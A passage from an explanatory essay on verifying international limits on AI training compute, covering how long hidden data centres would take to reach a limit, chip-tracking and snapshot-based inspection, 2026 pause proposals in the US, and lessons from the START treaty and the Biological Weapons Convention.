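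Suppose the limit were 10²⁷ calculations, about two and a half times the largest training run of mid-2025. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but developers typically get around 40 percent of that. The table shows how long a cheater with a hidden data centre would need to reach the limit. The last column assumes that the cheater waits two years while better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of 2.8 each year.

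| Hidden H100 chips | Power needed | Time to reach the limit | Time for the same ability, starting two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 79 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 8 years | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 9.5 months | 5 weeks |
| 300,000 | 420 megawatts | 3 months | 12 days |

At first only the two largest sites are dangerous, and they are also the hardest to hide. Two years later a site with 10,000 chips, which needs no more power than a large factory, could achieve the same result in a year. A fixed limit therefore gets weaker as methods improve. Governments would have to keep lowering it, or restrict research on better methods, which is much harder to monitor.

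Counting chips is the most promising part of the task. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and they depend on machines from one Dutch manufacturer. Inspectors could therefore record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was where its owner said. But this gets harder as China builds its own industry. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they can still legally buy. Export controls slow China down now, but they also encourage it to make chips that foreigners don't know how to count.

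Inspectors also have to learn what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model data held in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors could check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched those records without seeing the whole model. Nobody has tried such a system between rival states, and it would need chips that their owners can't secretly alter.

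Inspection can endanger the state being inspected. An attacker could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets, and an inspector who understands a training run may be able to copy it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many agreements fail because the monitoring needed to catch a cheat would also expose an honest state to attack. Methods like Shavit's could help by revealing very little beyond whether a developer is obeying the rules.

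### Calls to stop, and the problem of cheating

Several groups in the United States asked for a slowdown in 2026, but they wanted different things. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted governments to be able to slow research down, while Anthropic delayed only its own training.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The article objects that the precursor traits cover models people already use.

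The bill hasn't become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Republican losses in that month's elections may help him, but Trump could veto any such law and has promised never to stifle the technology.

The usual objection to a pause is that it helps whoever cheats, and this objection is strongest when only one country pauses. The best Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones, so an American pause much longer than that could give China the lead. Chinese companies might slow down too, because they learn a lot from American models, but no government would want to depend on that.

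The objection is weaker against a pause that both countries can verify. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3.7-fold a year, a state that secretly trains with a tenth of its former compute reaches that ability about 21 months later than it would have openly. If methods improve more slowly during the pause, the delay is longer. An honest state that can detect cheating within a year could therefore resume its work in time. This reasoning fails if a small number of chips is enough for AI to improve itself quickly, and that possibility is also the best reason for a pause.

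Hendrycks and colleagues think that a moratorium would be ineffective without a way to verify it, and that armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They would back any limits with the threat of sabotage. An agreement needs some penalty for cheating, but it could start with milder ones than sabotage, such as cutting off the violator's supply of chips or ending the pause.

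### A treaty that held and a treaty that failed

The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to 6,000 counted nuclear warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each. Both met the limits by the deadline in December 2001, and the treaty ran its full term to 2009. Each side could observe the other's missile silos and submarine bases by satellite. Each also sent inspectors to the other's bases and shared the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. To cheat on a large scale, a government would have had to hide bus-sized weapons and the crews who looked after them.

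The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union violated it with a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992, three years after a senior scientist defected and described it to the British.

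AI has something in common with both nuclear and biological weapons. Data centres are large and few, like missile silos, so a limit on chips could work somewhat as START did. But the work done inside them is more like biology, where the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Casar's ban on self-improving AI would be harder to police than a limit on hardware, but it targets the danger more directly.

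START also had a political advantage that an AI treaty would lack. By 1991 the two sides had roughly equal arsenals, and both were willing to stay equal. In AI, the United States is ahead and wants to stay ahead, while China wants to catch up. For a treaty to work, either the United States would have to give up its lead and accept equal limits, or China would have to accept limits that kept it in second place.
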